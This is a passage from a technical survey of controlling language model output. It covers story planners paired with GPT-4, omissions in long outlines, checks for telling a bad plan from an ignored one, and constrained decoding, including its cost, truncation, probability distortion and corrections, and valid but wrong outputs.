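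*There and Back Again* (Kelly, Calderwood and colleagues, 2023) combined such a planner, Glaive, with GPT-4. Glaive also requires every action to serve a goal of the character who performs it. GPT-4 wrote one-page stories from the formal description, with or without Glaive's plan. The researchers closely read 12 stories of each kind, based on four hand-written story worlds.

The stories written with a plan contained all the necessary actions. Without a plan, GPT-4 sometimes missed the author's goals. In one story world, the goals were for Zoe and a lizard to become friends and for the lizard to die. The story without a plan ended with the two exploring the universe together, while the one with a plan ended with Zoe mourning the lizard.

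None of the 12 stories had missing actions, which is encouraging but weak evidence that GPT-4 includes every planned action. By the usual calculation for a sample without failures, up to 22% of such stories could omit one. The stories also had faults that a count of actions would not reveal. Some reduced a major event to one sentence, such as "Indiana managed to defeat the Nazis". Others introduced a character who then had nothing to do. GPT-4 had followed the plan in each case, but the plan did not specify how much space to give an event.

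The researchers also had GPT-4 write the formal descriptions, to save people the work. Given 200 existing stories, it produced a description that Glaive could process for 77% of them, after one chance to fix errors. Glaive found a plan for only 34%. Even then, the plan could be poor. In one original story, Tom finds a pretty stone, hides it and surprises Sue with it. Glaive's plan had five steps:

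1. Sue finds the stone.
2. Tom finds the stone.
3. Tom plays with the stone.
4. Tom gives the stone to Sue.
5. Sue plays with the stone.

This plan is valid because GPT-4's description leaves out the rule that only one person can have the stone at a time. But the plan ruins the surprise, since Sue has already found her present. A model that followed it perfectly would write a strange story, because causal soundness is guaranteed only in the world as GPT-4 described it.

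Looser rules need less work. In *Guiding and Diversifying LLM-Based Story Generation via Answer Set Programming*, Wang and Kreminski (2024) plan the purpose of each scene, such as introducing a character or adding an obstacle or a twist, instead of the characters' actions. Their rules are written in answer set programming, a method in which the user describes what makes a solution valid and a solver finds all the valid solutions. One rule forbids two scenes in a row with the same purpose. Another forbids conflict between characters before the story has introduced at least two. With 15 rules, the solver produced 401,990 different outlines of seven scenes each. The program picks one outline at random, and GPT-3.5 writes one paragraph per scene.

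The resulting stories were more varied than those GPT-3.5 wrote without outlines. Wang and Kreminski generated ten stories with each method for each of six premises, embedded every paragraph, and measured the similarity between paragraphs at the same position. Outlines reduced the similarity throughout. But GPT-3.5 got no scene instructions when it wrote without outlines, so the comparison cannot show whether the rules helped or whether any random instructions would have had the same effect. The study did not use human readers or count how many scenes fulfilled their purpose.

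A random outline adds variety, but Wang and Kreminski point out that it also reduces the user's influence on the story by adding content the user did not choose. They suggest letting users switch rules on and off, for example to require scenes in which characters bond.

In *Planning Stories Neurally*, Farrell and Ware (2024) reversed the roles. Their symbolic planner builds the story, and a language model estimates which events it should explore first. These estimates helped the planner in most of the story worlds they tested. A bad estimate may lengthen the search, but the planner still checks every event's preconditions. As with the fast planner of Moryossef and colleagues, the guarantee covers the plan but not the text a neural realiser writes from it.

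The evidence on story planning is therefore uneven:

| System | Did the planned content appear? | Was the story better? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | 71% of events, compared with 86% in human stories | Yes, by a wide margin over a plain network |
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | About 72% of plot words, in order | Yes, in direct comparisons |
| Kelly and colleagues | All necessary actions in 12 stories | It met the author's goals more reliably, but had gaps in the telling |
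| Wang and Kreminski | Not measured | More varied; no human readers |

All four used models that are now old. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025) notes that language models have recently become considerably better at writing coherent stories and following prompts, although noticeable weaknesses remain. A current model would probably need less help to keep a shopping story on topic, so a plan is likely to help less than it did in 2019.

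### Many facts and long outlines

The chance of an omission grows with the length of the outline, just as the chance of an error grows with the number of facts. If a model covers each point 98% of the time, independently of the others, it covers every point in a 50-point outline only 36% of the time.

The rate per point could also get worse as the list grows. The data from Kochelka and colleagues allow a rough test, because their sets contained between one and nine facts. The table gives the average faithfulness scores from both judges:

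| Generator | Judge | 1 fact | 2–3 facts | 4–9 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (large) | Kimi | 4.95 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| gpt-oss-120b (large) | DeepSeek | 4.95 | 4.75 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3.5 122B (large) | Kimi | 4.95 | 4.89 | 4.81 |
| Qwen3.5 122B (large) | DeepSeek | 4.94 | 4.72 | 4.60 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (medium) | Kimi | 4.67 | 4.41 | 4.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (medium) | DeepSeek | 4.73 | 4.24 | 4.00 |

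By Kimi's scores, Qwen3.5 122B lost 0.05 points on single facts and 0.19 on sets of four or more. If every fact has the same risk of error and each error loses one point, the loss on the longer sets should be at least four times as large, or 0.20. The observed loss is very close to that, so the model probably made more errors because it had more facts to express. DeepSeek's scores suggest a steeper decline between one fact and two or three.

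For gpt-oss-120b, the judges disagreed on whether there was any decline. Kimi may have missed errors in longer texts, or DeepSeek may have found errors that weren't there. They also disagreed about the kind of error. On the same texts, Kimi reported about a third as many unsupported additions as DeepSeek but, outside Upper Sorbian, three to four times as many omissions. The choice of judge would therefore affect whether a developer tried to stop the model from inventing facts or from leaving them out.

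Extrapolating from nine facts to a long outline is risky, because performance can stay level and then drop sharply. When Handschuh and colleagues put rules in the prompt, the model did well in interviews of up to 48 questions but got about half of the longest interviews wrong. Adherence in the book-writing study also declined after the first chapter. Developers should therefore test outlines as long as those the finished system will use.

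A description of a system's design cannot replace such a test. *STORYTELLER* (2025), for example, describes a writing stage in which the model "adheres strictly" to fixed plot points. A prompt can include this instruction, but only counting how many of the plot points appear in the finished stories can show how strictly the model adheres to them.

One way to reduce the load is to give the model one item at a time. Zhai and colleagues did this, but the network controlled when to move to the next item, and it left out some events. In Wang and Kreminski's system, the program controls this instead. It requests one paragraph for each scene, so every scene gets a paragraph, although the paragraph may not follow the outline. But the model writes each paragraph without access to the later scenes. If scene six needs a rival, the model may already have written in scene three that the hero has no enemies.

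### Telling a bad plan from an ignored plan

When a planned text turns out badly, the developer needs to know which part to fix. A better planner will not help if the realiser ignores its plans, and stricter adherence will not help if the plans are wrong. Five checks can separate the two faults:

1. **Judge the plan before reading the text.** Ask whether a text that followed the plan perfectly would be acceptable. A program can check that every required fact is present, but a person has to notice that Sue already has the stone.
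2. **Compare the text with the plan, item by item.** Include some texts that people wrote from similar plans. If the checker finds only 86% of the items there, a generated text cannot be expected to reach 100%.
3. **Generate the text without the plan.** Count how many of the planned items appear anyway. Most shopping stories mention paying, so a text that does so may owe nothing to the plan. In the experiment by Reed and colleagues, the number of sentences was right about a fifth of the time even without the token that specified it.
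4. **Change one item in the plan and generate the text again.** For the newsletter, swap the employer and the birthplace. If the order in the text stays the same, the model is ignoring that part of the plan. Changing one item is better than shuffling them all, since very unusual plans reduce adherence by themselves.
5. **Supply a better plan.** It can come from a person or a stronger model. If the text improves while adherence stays about the same, the original planner was at fault.

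The fifth check explains the disappointing summaries in the study by Grenander and colleagues. The small model included 92% of the planned events, but its summaries were no more accurate than those it wrote without a plan. With plans from a stronger model, the share of true claims rose from 74% to 85%. Most of the problem was therefore in the plans, which the researchers could not have found by measuring adherence alone.

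The first two checks also show how common each fault is. Suppose a developer applies them to 200 newsletter items and records whether each finished text is acceptable (these figures are invented):

| Plan | Text | Acceptable | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Follows the plan | 140 | 6 |
| Good | Departs from the plan | 8 | 22 |
| Bad | Follows the plan | 0 | 15 |
| Bad | Departs from the plan | 5 | 4 |

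Making the model follow its plans more strictly could fix up to 22 of the 47 faulty items, those in which it did not follow a good plan. But it would also spoil the five items in which the model departed from a bad plan and produced an acceptable text, as it might by correcting a wrong date, so the net gain would be at most 17 items. A better planner could fix up to 19, the faulty items that had bad plans, without spoiling those five. The remaining six faulty items followed a good plan and need a different remedy, since their faults lie in something the plan does not specify, such as the wording or the space given to each fact.

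## Enforcing rules while the text is generated

Unlike a plan in the prompt, a rule enforced by constrained decoding holds however strongly the model's training favors something else.

### The algorithm

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure, which repeats four steps:

1. The network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability.
2. A parser, which keeps track of how the text so far fits the rule, lists the tokens that could still lead to a legal output.
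3. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, a step called masking.
4. The program rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks a token.

Let p(v) be the probability that the network gives token v, and let A be the set of tokens on the parser's list. The new probability of a token in A is

q(v) = p(v) / Σ p(w), where the sum covers every token w in A

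and q(v) is zero for every other token.

Suppose the newsletter system has to record how many children John has in JSON, a data format that other programs can read. The schema allows one field, `children`, with a whole number of one or two digits. With invented probabilities, a run could go like this:

| Text so far | Network's probabilities | Legal tokens | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `Sure` 0.70, `{"children":` 0.20, `John` 0.10 | `{"children":` | `{"children":` 1.00 |
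| `{"children":` | `two` 0.60, `2` 0.25, `"` 0.10, `3` 0.05 | `2`, `3` | `2` 0.83, `3` 0.17 |
| `{"children":2` | `}` 0.50, `,` 0.30, `kids` 0.18, `0` 0.02 | `}`, `0` | `}` 0.96, `0` 0.04 |
| `{"children":2}` | any | end marker | end marker 1.00 |

The mask ensures that the output always fits the schema. Without it, this model would probably have started with "Sure" and written "two" as a word. Even with the mask, the number of John's children is wrong in about one run in six, appearing as three or thirty-something instead of two.

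The program needs the network's probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that the method cannot run on a service that keeps those probabilities private, so developers using such a service depend on the provider to apply the rule.

Enforcing rules is also difficult because they describe characters, while models produce tokens. A single token might contain a digit and a closing bracket, and the same characters can often be split into tokens in several ways. Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, found that the split can affect the content. When the program inserted required text in an unusual split, a model that normally extracted the name "Jean-Luc" wrote "Just-Luc Moreau". Using the split that the model's own tokenizer would produce avoided the problem.

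### Rules that a parser can enforce

The simplest rules are regular expressions, patterns such as "one or two digits". A program converts the pattern into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, each with its own list of legal next characters. This is enough for dates, product codes and flat records, but not for brackets nested to any depth, because a fixed number of states cannot record how many brackets are open. Parsers for context-free grammars solve this with a stack, adding an item for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. Nested JSON, SQL database queries and most programming language syntax need such a grammar.

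A program can also write a new grammar for each input. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* gives grammars for 14 language tasks, and 13 of these grammars depend on the input. The exception, for extracting fact triples from text, is a fixed grammar that limits the model to 2.7 million entity names and 888 relations from the Wikidata database. A company could use a much smaller grammar that lists only its own staff and offices.

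The algorithm handles required words less well. If a text must contain "London" and "IBM", nearly any unfinished text can still become legal, because the missing words can always come later. The mask therefore removes only the end marker until both words have appeared. This doesn't help the model place the words naturally, so it may finish its sentence and then add them at the end. The automaton also has to track which words have appeared, which takes 2ⁿ states for *n* words in any order.

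Type rules catch errors that grammar rules miss. In program code, `total + name` can be grammatical and still fail because `name` holds text instead of a number. A parser that keeps a list of the declared variables and their types can stop the generator from choosing `name` after `total +`. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) tested such rules on code for graphics processors, written by a very small model with 0.6 billion weights. All 8 samples compiled with the type rules, and none of 8 did without them. The samples are few, but the difference is too large to be chance. The rules slowed generation by a little over 10% compared with ordinary masking.

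### The cost in time

A naive parser tests every token in the vocabulary at every step, and current vocabularies have between 128,000 and 262,000 tokens. Engines for constrained decoding avoid most of these tests by preparing parts of the answer in advance. Yongmin Li, Yihong Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, timed several engines against their own, PSC, using the vocabulary of Llama 3:

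| Engine | Milliseconds per token, Java | Milliseconds per token, JSON schemas |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 | 26 |
| GreatGramma | 21 | 8.6 |
| LLGuidance | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| PSC | 0.002 | 0.002 |

If the network takes 10 milliseconds per token and the rule checking doesn't overlap with it, LLGuidance adds less than 1% to the generation time for JSON and about 14% for Java, while XGrammar makes generating Java about 32 times slower. PSC adds almost no time during generation, but its preparation takes about half a minute for an average JSON schema, 8 minutes for Java and 78 minutes for SQL, and uses up to 255 gigabytes of memory. The results can be reused for every model with the same vocabulary.

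Preparation time matters most for agents, which may need a new grammar for every request because the available tools change. *XGrammar-2* (Linzhang Li, Yixin Dong and colleagues, 2026) cut preparation time from over 1,000 milliseconds to about 10 by reusing the parts that grammars share. Complete requests then took at most 6% longer than without constraints. SGLang and vLLM, two open-source programs for running language models, include XGrammar-2.

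These researchers also found that the older XGrammar added little time per token, while LLGuidance took over 1 millisecond with one tool-calling format. This nearly reverses the ranking in the table. The two studies used different grammars, so developers should time the engines on their own rules.

Constraints can speed up generation. In the example with John's children, only one token is legal at the first position, so the program can insert it without running the network. Asadulaev did this for six data extraction tasks on a laptop. The program inserted 31% of the tokens and needed 0.69 runs of the network per token, compared with 1.01 for free text. The tasks took 1.9 seconds, compared with 3.3 for an engine that only masked illegal tokens. The advantage shrinks on a server that handles many requests at once, and it disappeared in a test with 16 simultaneous requests.

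### Making the output follow a plan

Rules can also come from a text plan. *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) enforces plans for an assistant that describes restaurants and weather. The plans are trees that contain the facts and the relations between them. One plan specifies the name of a restaurant, followed by a contrast between its high prices and its high rating.

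The researchers trained a network to write the reply with the plan's labels around the matching words, roughly as "[inform [name JJ's Pub] is] [contrast [price expensive] but [rating highly rated]]". While the network writes, a program checks every bracket against the plan:

- It accepts an opening bracket only if the plan has that item at that point in the tree and the text has not covered it yet.
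- It accepts a closing bracket only if the text has covered everything the plan puts inside. If the plan repeats a value, such as a date, one mention is enough.

Most items can come in any order, so "highly rated but expensive" is also allowed. "Highly rated and expensive" is not, because it lacks the contrast. The decoder uses beam search, which extends several unfinished texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. It discards texts early if they break the plan, which leaves room for others.

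People judged whether the replies were correct. The hard cases include contrasts and, for weather, justifications and combinations of facts that were missing from the training data:

| Network's input | Restaurants | Restaurants, hard cases | Weather | Weather, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts | 64% | 31% | 77% | 79% |
| List with control tokens, as in Reed and colleagues | 69% | 42% | 82% | 84% |
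| Tree | 84% | 54% | 88% | 86% |
| Tree, enforced during decoding | 86% | 66% | 92% | 93% |

For restaurants, most of the gain came from giving the network the tree, which is soft guidance. Enforcement added 2 points overall and 12 on the hard cases, compared with 4 and 7 for weather.

Even with enforcement, 14% of the restaurant replies and 8% of the weather replies were wrong. Some of these errors arose because the program checked the brackets but not the words. The network sometimes wrote about a fact that was not in the plan and left out the brackets, so the program had nothing to reject. It could also put the wrong words inside the right brackets. Other apparent errors arose because the restaurant plans, which were extracted automatically from human texts, sometimes lacked a fact.

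For about 1.5% of the weather inputs, the system found no legal reply. In most of these cases, the network got stuck and produced text like "will be be be". Balakrishnan and colleagues excluded these inputs from every system's scores. Counting them as failures would lower the weather result from 91.8% to about 90.4%.

The network was small and predated current language models, but the checks don't depend on its design. According to White, one of the researchers, later work combined the checks with pre-trained models and reduced the training data needed for a difficult dataset to a few hundred examples.

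### When generation runs out of tokens

If the parser is correct, masking guarantees that every unfinished text can still become a legal one. The parser allows the end marker only when the text is complete, so any text that reaches the marker is legal. But a text may not reach it, because developers normally limit the number of tokens, and generation stops at that limit even if the text is incomplete. For example, it could stop at `{"children":2`, which is a legal beginning but will be rejected by any program that expects JSON.

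In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) had models write 100 JSON records with a limit of 120 tokens, more than enough for the correct answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, 64% of the outputs were readable JSON without masking, compared with 88% to 96% with four common masking engines. With Qwen2.5 7B, masking made little difference (94% without it, 92% to 95% with it).

Raising the limit only partly solves the problem. When the researchers raised it to 4,096 tokens, up to 100% of outputs were readable, but the share that matched the required schema hardly improved. Opening another list or object is often legal, and a mask doesn't indicate when to start closing them instead.

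A better solution is to calculate the smallest number of tokens needed to complete the text from each state of the parser. If K tokens are left, the program allows a token only if the text could then be completed within the remaining K − 1. For example, when one token is left after `{"children":2`, only the closing bracket is allowed. With this rule, all outputs in the tests by Collura and colleagues were readable and matched the schema. Each took about 4 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.6 to 3.5 seconds for the masking engines. Preparation took 0.3 seconds for an average JSON schema but 3 hours and 40 minutes for SQL. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) uses a faster approximation of the minimum token count for JSON.

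Reserving a few tokens for the end of the text works for some formats. In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), completing a cut-off text took at most 8 tokens, mostly closing brackets, in one notation for sentence meanings, but up to 40 in another.

A rule that guarantees the output ends validly within a token limit can cause content to be lost. With very tight limits, Asadulaev got 90 valid outputs out of 90 with such a rule and 3 out of 90 without it. One task was to record an event and its attendees. With 320 tokens, the record listed three people. With 48, it listed one, with only "Dr." as the name, and with 32 it listed no attendees and left the venue and city blank. All three records were valid, so a validity check would not catch the missing content, and developers who use this rule should log every output that comes close to the limit.

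### Why masking changes the model's preferences

Masking also has a statistical side effect. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a model that writes five bits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time. Without constraints, each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. Suppose a rule allows only 17 of them: 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1.

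The model has no preference among the strings, so the 17 legal ones should remain equally likely. Their total probability was 17/32, and the correct share of 00000 is therefore

(1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17, or about 6%.

Masking produces a different result. Both bits are legal at the first step, because each can lead to a legal string, so the program picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the only legal continuation is another 0, and rescaling raises its probability from 1/2 to 1. The same happens at the next three steps. The probability of 00000 is therefore

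1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/2.

Each string that starts with 1 gets a probability of 1/2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/32, or about 3%. The string 00000 is 16 times as likely as any other, although the model gave them all the same probability.

This happens because 15 of the 16 strings that start with 0 are illegal. Their probability should be shared among all the legal strings, but the mask removes them only after the program has chosen 0 as the first character, so all of it goes to 00000.

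In real text, the same effect can lead a model into a bad sentence. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the most probable words, "great" and "huge", are illegal. Greedy decoding picks "real" because it is slightly more probable than the other legal words. The only legal continuation is then "disaster", but the correct output was "major success".

The ideal distribution keeps the model's relative preferences among complete legal texts. For a legal text y, it is

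p(y | legal) = p(y) / Σ p(z), where the sum covers every legal text z.

To generate from the model's distribution restricted to legal texts, one token at a time, the program would have to multiply the probability of each token v by c(v), the probability that the model, continuing freely after v, would produce a legal text. In the example, a string that starts with 1 is always legal, so c(1) = 1. A string that starts with 0 is legal only if the next four digits are also 0, so c(0) = (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The products are 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. Rescaled to sum to 1, they give the correct probabilities, 16/17 for 1 and 1/17 for 0.

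Masking replaces c(v) with 1 for every legal token. This is harmless if c(v) is about the same for all of them, for instance because the model nearly always writes legal text. A prompt that clearly explains the format therefore reduces both the distortion and the number of tokens the mask removes.

Calculating c(v) exactly is generally impractical because it means adding up the probabilities of all legal continuations. With five bits there are at most 16. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible continuations of 20 tokens, and the network has to process each one to give its probability. A grammar can show which continuations are legal, but not how probable the model makes them.

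Letting the model write freely and discarding every illegal text is a simple way to produce the ideal distribution. In the example, this takes an average of 32/17, or about 1.9, attempts. If only one text in 1,000 is legal, it takes an average of 1,000.

### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues introduced **grammar-aligned decoding** in 2024 with an algorithm called ASAp. It first assumes that every legal beginning will lead to a legal text, then lowers its estimates as it finds illegal continuations. Suppose it finds in the five-bit example that 01 is illegal. It subtracts the 1/4 probability of 01 from the 1/2 for strings that start with 0. That leaves 1/4, against 1/2 for strings that start with 1, so the share of 00000 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. After it finds that 001, 0001 and 00001 are illegal too, the share falls to 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17.

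Four discoveries are enough here, but *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the number of illegal sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the text. ASAp has to find each one before it can correct for it. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the results can take thousands of samples to start converging.

Several sampling methods from 2025 generate more than one candidate and correct the proportions afterwards. Importance sampling gives each text a weight, which is the product of the probabilities that the mask left at each step. For 00000, the mask removed nothing at the first step and half the probability at each of the other four, so the weight is 1/16. All other strings have a weight of 1. Masking produces 00000 half the time, so its weighted share is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32, the same as that of every other string. Choosing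 among many candidates in proportion to their weights therefore comes close to the ideal distribution. A very low weight is also a useful warning sign that the rule pushed the model far from what it would otherwise have written.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies such weights to unfinished texts, dropping some texts and copying others. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* instead starts from one legal text and repeatedly proposes a revision, accepting or rejecting it with a probability chosen to bring the results closer to the ideal.

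Collura and colleagues tested GenLM, which implements sampling methods of this kind, on database questions. With Llama 3.2 3B and five candidates, 49% of its queries returned the right result, compared with 40% for a masking engine and 46% without constraints. Each query took 4.2 seconds, compared with 2.0 for masking and 0.5 without constraints. With Qwen2.5 7B and four candidates, GenLM did worse than the unconstrained model (52% against 61%), so the extra computation doesn't always improve accuracy.

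**Learning from the parser.** Özgü and colleagues estimate c(v) in advance. They generate 1,000 texts without constraints and note which are legal. For every token in these texts, they record the token and the parser's state, including any half-finished symbol. They then train a small statistical model on this record to predict whether the finished text will be legal. During generation, the program multiplies each legal token's probability by the prediction. The mask still blocks illegal tokens, so a poor prediction can only distort the proportions among legal ones.

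The researchers tested this on 14 grammars for short formulas, using Mistral 7B, a model from 2023. They measured the distance from the ideal distribution by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. For masking in the five-bit example, it is 0.47. The table gives averages over the 14 grammars:

| Method | Divergence from the ideal | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 3.0 |
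| ASAp, stopped after 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.6 |
| Parser-based correction, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.6 |
| Parser-based correction, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.5 |

Logistic regression, the simpler of the two statistical models, was faster than plain masking, probably because it steered the model away from beginnings that only long texts could complete. ASAp did poorly partly because 100 samples are far too few for it, but more would have taken too long. On the full SQL grammar, it took about 84 minutes to produce a single text. In a smaller test, the sampling method that revises a legal text was 2.4 to 20 times slower than the parser-based correction.

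Training the correction takes up to five minutes, plus the time to generate the 1,000 texts, and developers have to repeat this for each model and grammar. The model must also sometimes write text that follows the grammar unaided, since otherwise there are no successes to learn from. Logistic regression came closer to the ideal than masking on three of four database queries, but was further away on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables.

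**Training the model under the rule.** These corrections all aim to restore the model's original probabilities, which may be wrong. GrammarRL, by Tuccio and colleagues, instead trains the model to write better texts within the grammar. For each input, it generates four legal candidates and scores them with a frozen copy of the original model. The score combines the probability of the output given the input with the probability of the input given the output, both calculated without the mask. The first penalizes texts that are legal but unnatural, and the second penalizes vague texts that would fit almost any input. Training then makes the higher-scoring candidates more probable, without requiring correct answers written by people.

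The researchers tested the method on three tasks: translating English into glosses, the written labels for signs in a sign language; classifying scientific abstracts; and finding names in news texts. The scores are BLEU for the glosses and F1 for the other two tasks, all on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task | Llama model | Masking, greedy | Masking, beam search | GrammarRL, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
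| Glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| Glosses | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Abstracts | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Abstracts | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Names | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Averaged over all tasks and three model sizes, GrammarRL scored 9.8 points higher than greedy decoding with a mask, and it takes no longer to run. But beam search found names better than GrammarRL without any training, using about three times as much computation as greedy decoding. Sampling methods that generated ten times as much text also beat the 1B version of GrammarRL at classifying abstracts (44.2 against 40.0), though their best result on glosses was far lower (34.6 against 55.4). GrammarRL must be retrained whenever the grammar changes, so it is practical for a fixed format with many inputs but not for an agent whose tools change with every request.

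## When valid output is wrong

An enforced schema can guarantee that the duration field of a calendar entry contains a whole number, but the number can still be wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 200 meeting requests and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

The model had to turn each request into a JSON object with the date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. In one version only the prompt described the object. In the other, constrained decoding also enforced a schema:

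| Result | Prompt only | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid objects | 200 | 200 |
| Correct objects | 183 | 96 |
| Only the duration wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several fields wrong | 2 | 2 |

Every object was valid in both versions, but the share of correct ones fell from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case the user asked for 30 minutes with Leo, but the duration in the object was 180. The other fields were right, so a calendar program would have booked a three-hour meeting without warning.

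### Rules that do not reach the meaning

Ray's schema required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1, which allows 180 as well as 30. A program that finds the "30" in the request could write a schema for that one request that permits no other duration. All 104 failures included a wrong duration and only two also had a wrong topic, so this rule would have made 198 of the 200 objects correct if nothing else had changed. But a program that can find the duration can also copy it without a model. The model is useful for requests like "a quick chat before lunch", for which nobody can write the rule in advance.

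Enforcement also makes errors harder to notice. Ray gave three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights 1,000 short problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks, and asked for a JSON object containing only the answer. These are the results per 1,000 outputs, rounded:

| Result | Prompt only | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 385 | 0 |
| Valid but wrong | 495 | 889 |
| Valid and correct | 120 | 110 |

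Validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, but the number of usable answers hardly changed, and almost 400 more wrong ones passed the format check. Anyone who monitored only validity would have missed this. A system can retry an output that it rejects, but it passes a valid wrong answer on to the next program.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, got much better results from enforcement. The study tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as extracting the prices from a receipt or calling the right functions. Content accuracy is the average share of the content that was right:

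| Model | Valid without enforcement | Content accuracy without enforcement | Content accuracy with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 93% | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 93% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is for XGrammar, the better of the two engines tested. Enforcement made every output valid, and accuracy rose for every model that had room to improve. On the receipt task, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", without enforcement. With enforcement, the schema allowed only a number, so they wrote the correct 4.98. There were only 14 tasks, so each one changes accuracy by 7 percentage points and the exact figures mean little.

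In the one remaining failure, a task required two functions, one to search the web and one to send an email, and Qwen3 0.6B called only the search. Enforcement didn't help because the schema accepted any list with at least one call. A minimum of two would have forced a second call, but another search would have satisfied it. A rule requiring an email call would guarantee the call but would not control what the email said. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls and got full marks, although its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

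### Why enforcement helps in one test and hurts in another

A short calculation shows what masking can and cannot do to accuracy. Rescaling divides the probability of each legal token by their total, which is never more than 1, so no legal token becomes less probable. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes a legal text y without a mask, and let s₁ to sₙ be the totals at its n steps. The probability with a mask is

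q(y) = p(y) / (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ), which is at least p(y).

In the earlier example about John's children, the unmasked model writes `{"children":2}` with probability at most 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.025. With the mask, the probability rises to about 0.80. Legal texts that are wrong also become more probable. Only illegal texts become less probable, including "Sure, John has two children", which is correct but useless to a program that expects JSON.

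If the prompt stays the same and the parser accepts every valid text, masking cannot lower the expected share of outputs that are both valid and correct. With greedy decoding, masking doesn't change an output that was already valid. Masking can lower the share of answers that are correct regardless of format, because it removes correct answers in an invalid format and may replace them with wrong answers in a valid one.

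Chavan's results fit this calculation. The models used greedy decoding throughout, and enforcement mostly repaired outputs that would have been invalid. SmolLM2, one of Ray's three models, benefited in the same way. It often wrote invalid JSON without enforcement, and enforcement raised its accuracy from about 13% to 19%.

Ray's calendar test doesn't fit. All 200 objects were valid without enforcement, so the mask had almost nothing to remove, and accuracy should have stayed near 91.5%. Ray attributes the drop to a small model having too little capacity to solve a task and format the answer at the same time. But the model had to write the same kind of object in both versions. The versions more likely differed in some other way. For example, the decoding engine may have required a particular spacing or field order that the validity check didn't.

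Ray did not test this explanation but did find that SmolLM2's accuracy differed between two engines, vLLM and SGLang. Chavan's data contain a very small example of the same effect. Qwen3 4B wrote only valid outputs by itself, yet its content accuracy fell from 1.000 to 0.999 with the other engine, Outlines. With greedy decoding, that can happen only if the engine blocked something the validity check accepts or changed the calculation in some other way.

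To check for this problem before turning on enforcement, a developer can generate some outputs without it and run the correct ones through the parser that will enforce the rules. If the parser rejects any of them, the rules are too narrow.

### Rules that are themselves wrong

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, give names to the two ways in which a rule set can be wrong. It is incomplete if it rejects some acceptable outputs, and unsound if it accepts some unacceptable ones. They define the terms for programming languages, where "acceptable" means valid according to the language's specification, but the terms are just as useful for other kinds of output:

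| Rule | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The duration is a whole number of at least 1 | Unsound | Accepts 180 for a 30-minute meeting |
| The list contains at least one function call | Unsound | Accepts a list without the email |
| The office is on last year's list | Incomplete | Rejects an office that opened this year |
| The program defines each function before using it | Incomplete | Rejects many valid programs |

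An incomplete rule can cause errors, rather than just failing to stop them as an unsound rule does. Suppose a rule allows only cities on a list of offices, and a new colleague works in an office that is missing from the list. Without the rule, the model would probably have copied the right city from the database. With the rule, it has to print a wrong city, and the output still counts as valid.

Biagiola and colleagues tested an incomplete rule set with programs in TypeScript, a typed language. The decoder used a type checker that covers most of the language but not imports, user-defined types or calls to functions defined later in the program. Those calls are difficult to allow during generation because the parser would have to accept a name before knowing whether a definition will follow.

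The researchers compared programs written by six models with and without the type checker. At the lowest temperature, Qwen-2.5-32B passed all the tests for 82.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a collection of programming exercises, without the checker and 72.3% with it. On MBPP, a second collection, it scored 79.5% without the checker and 70.1% with it. The models did better without the checker in every comparison, although the difference was not significant in two.

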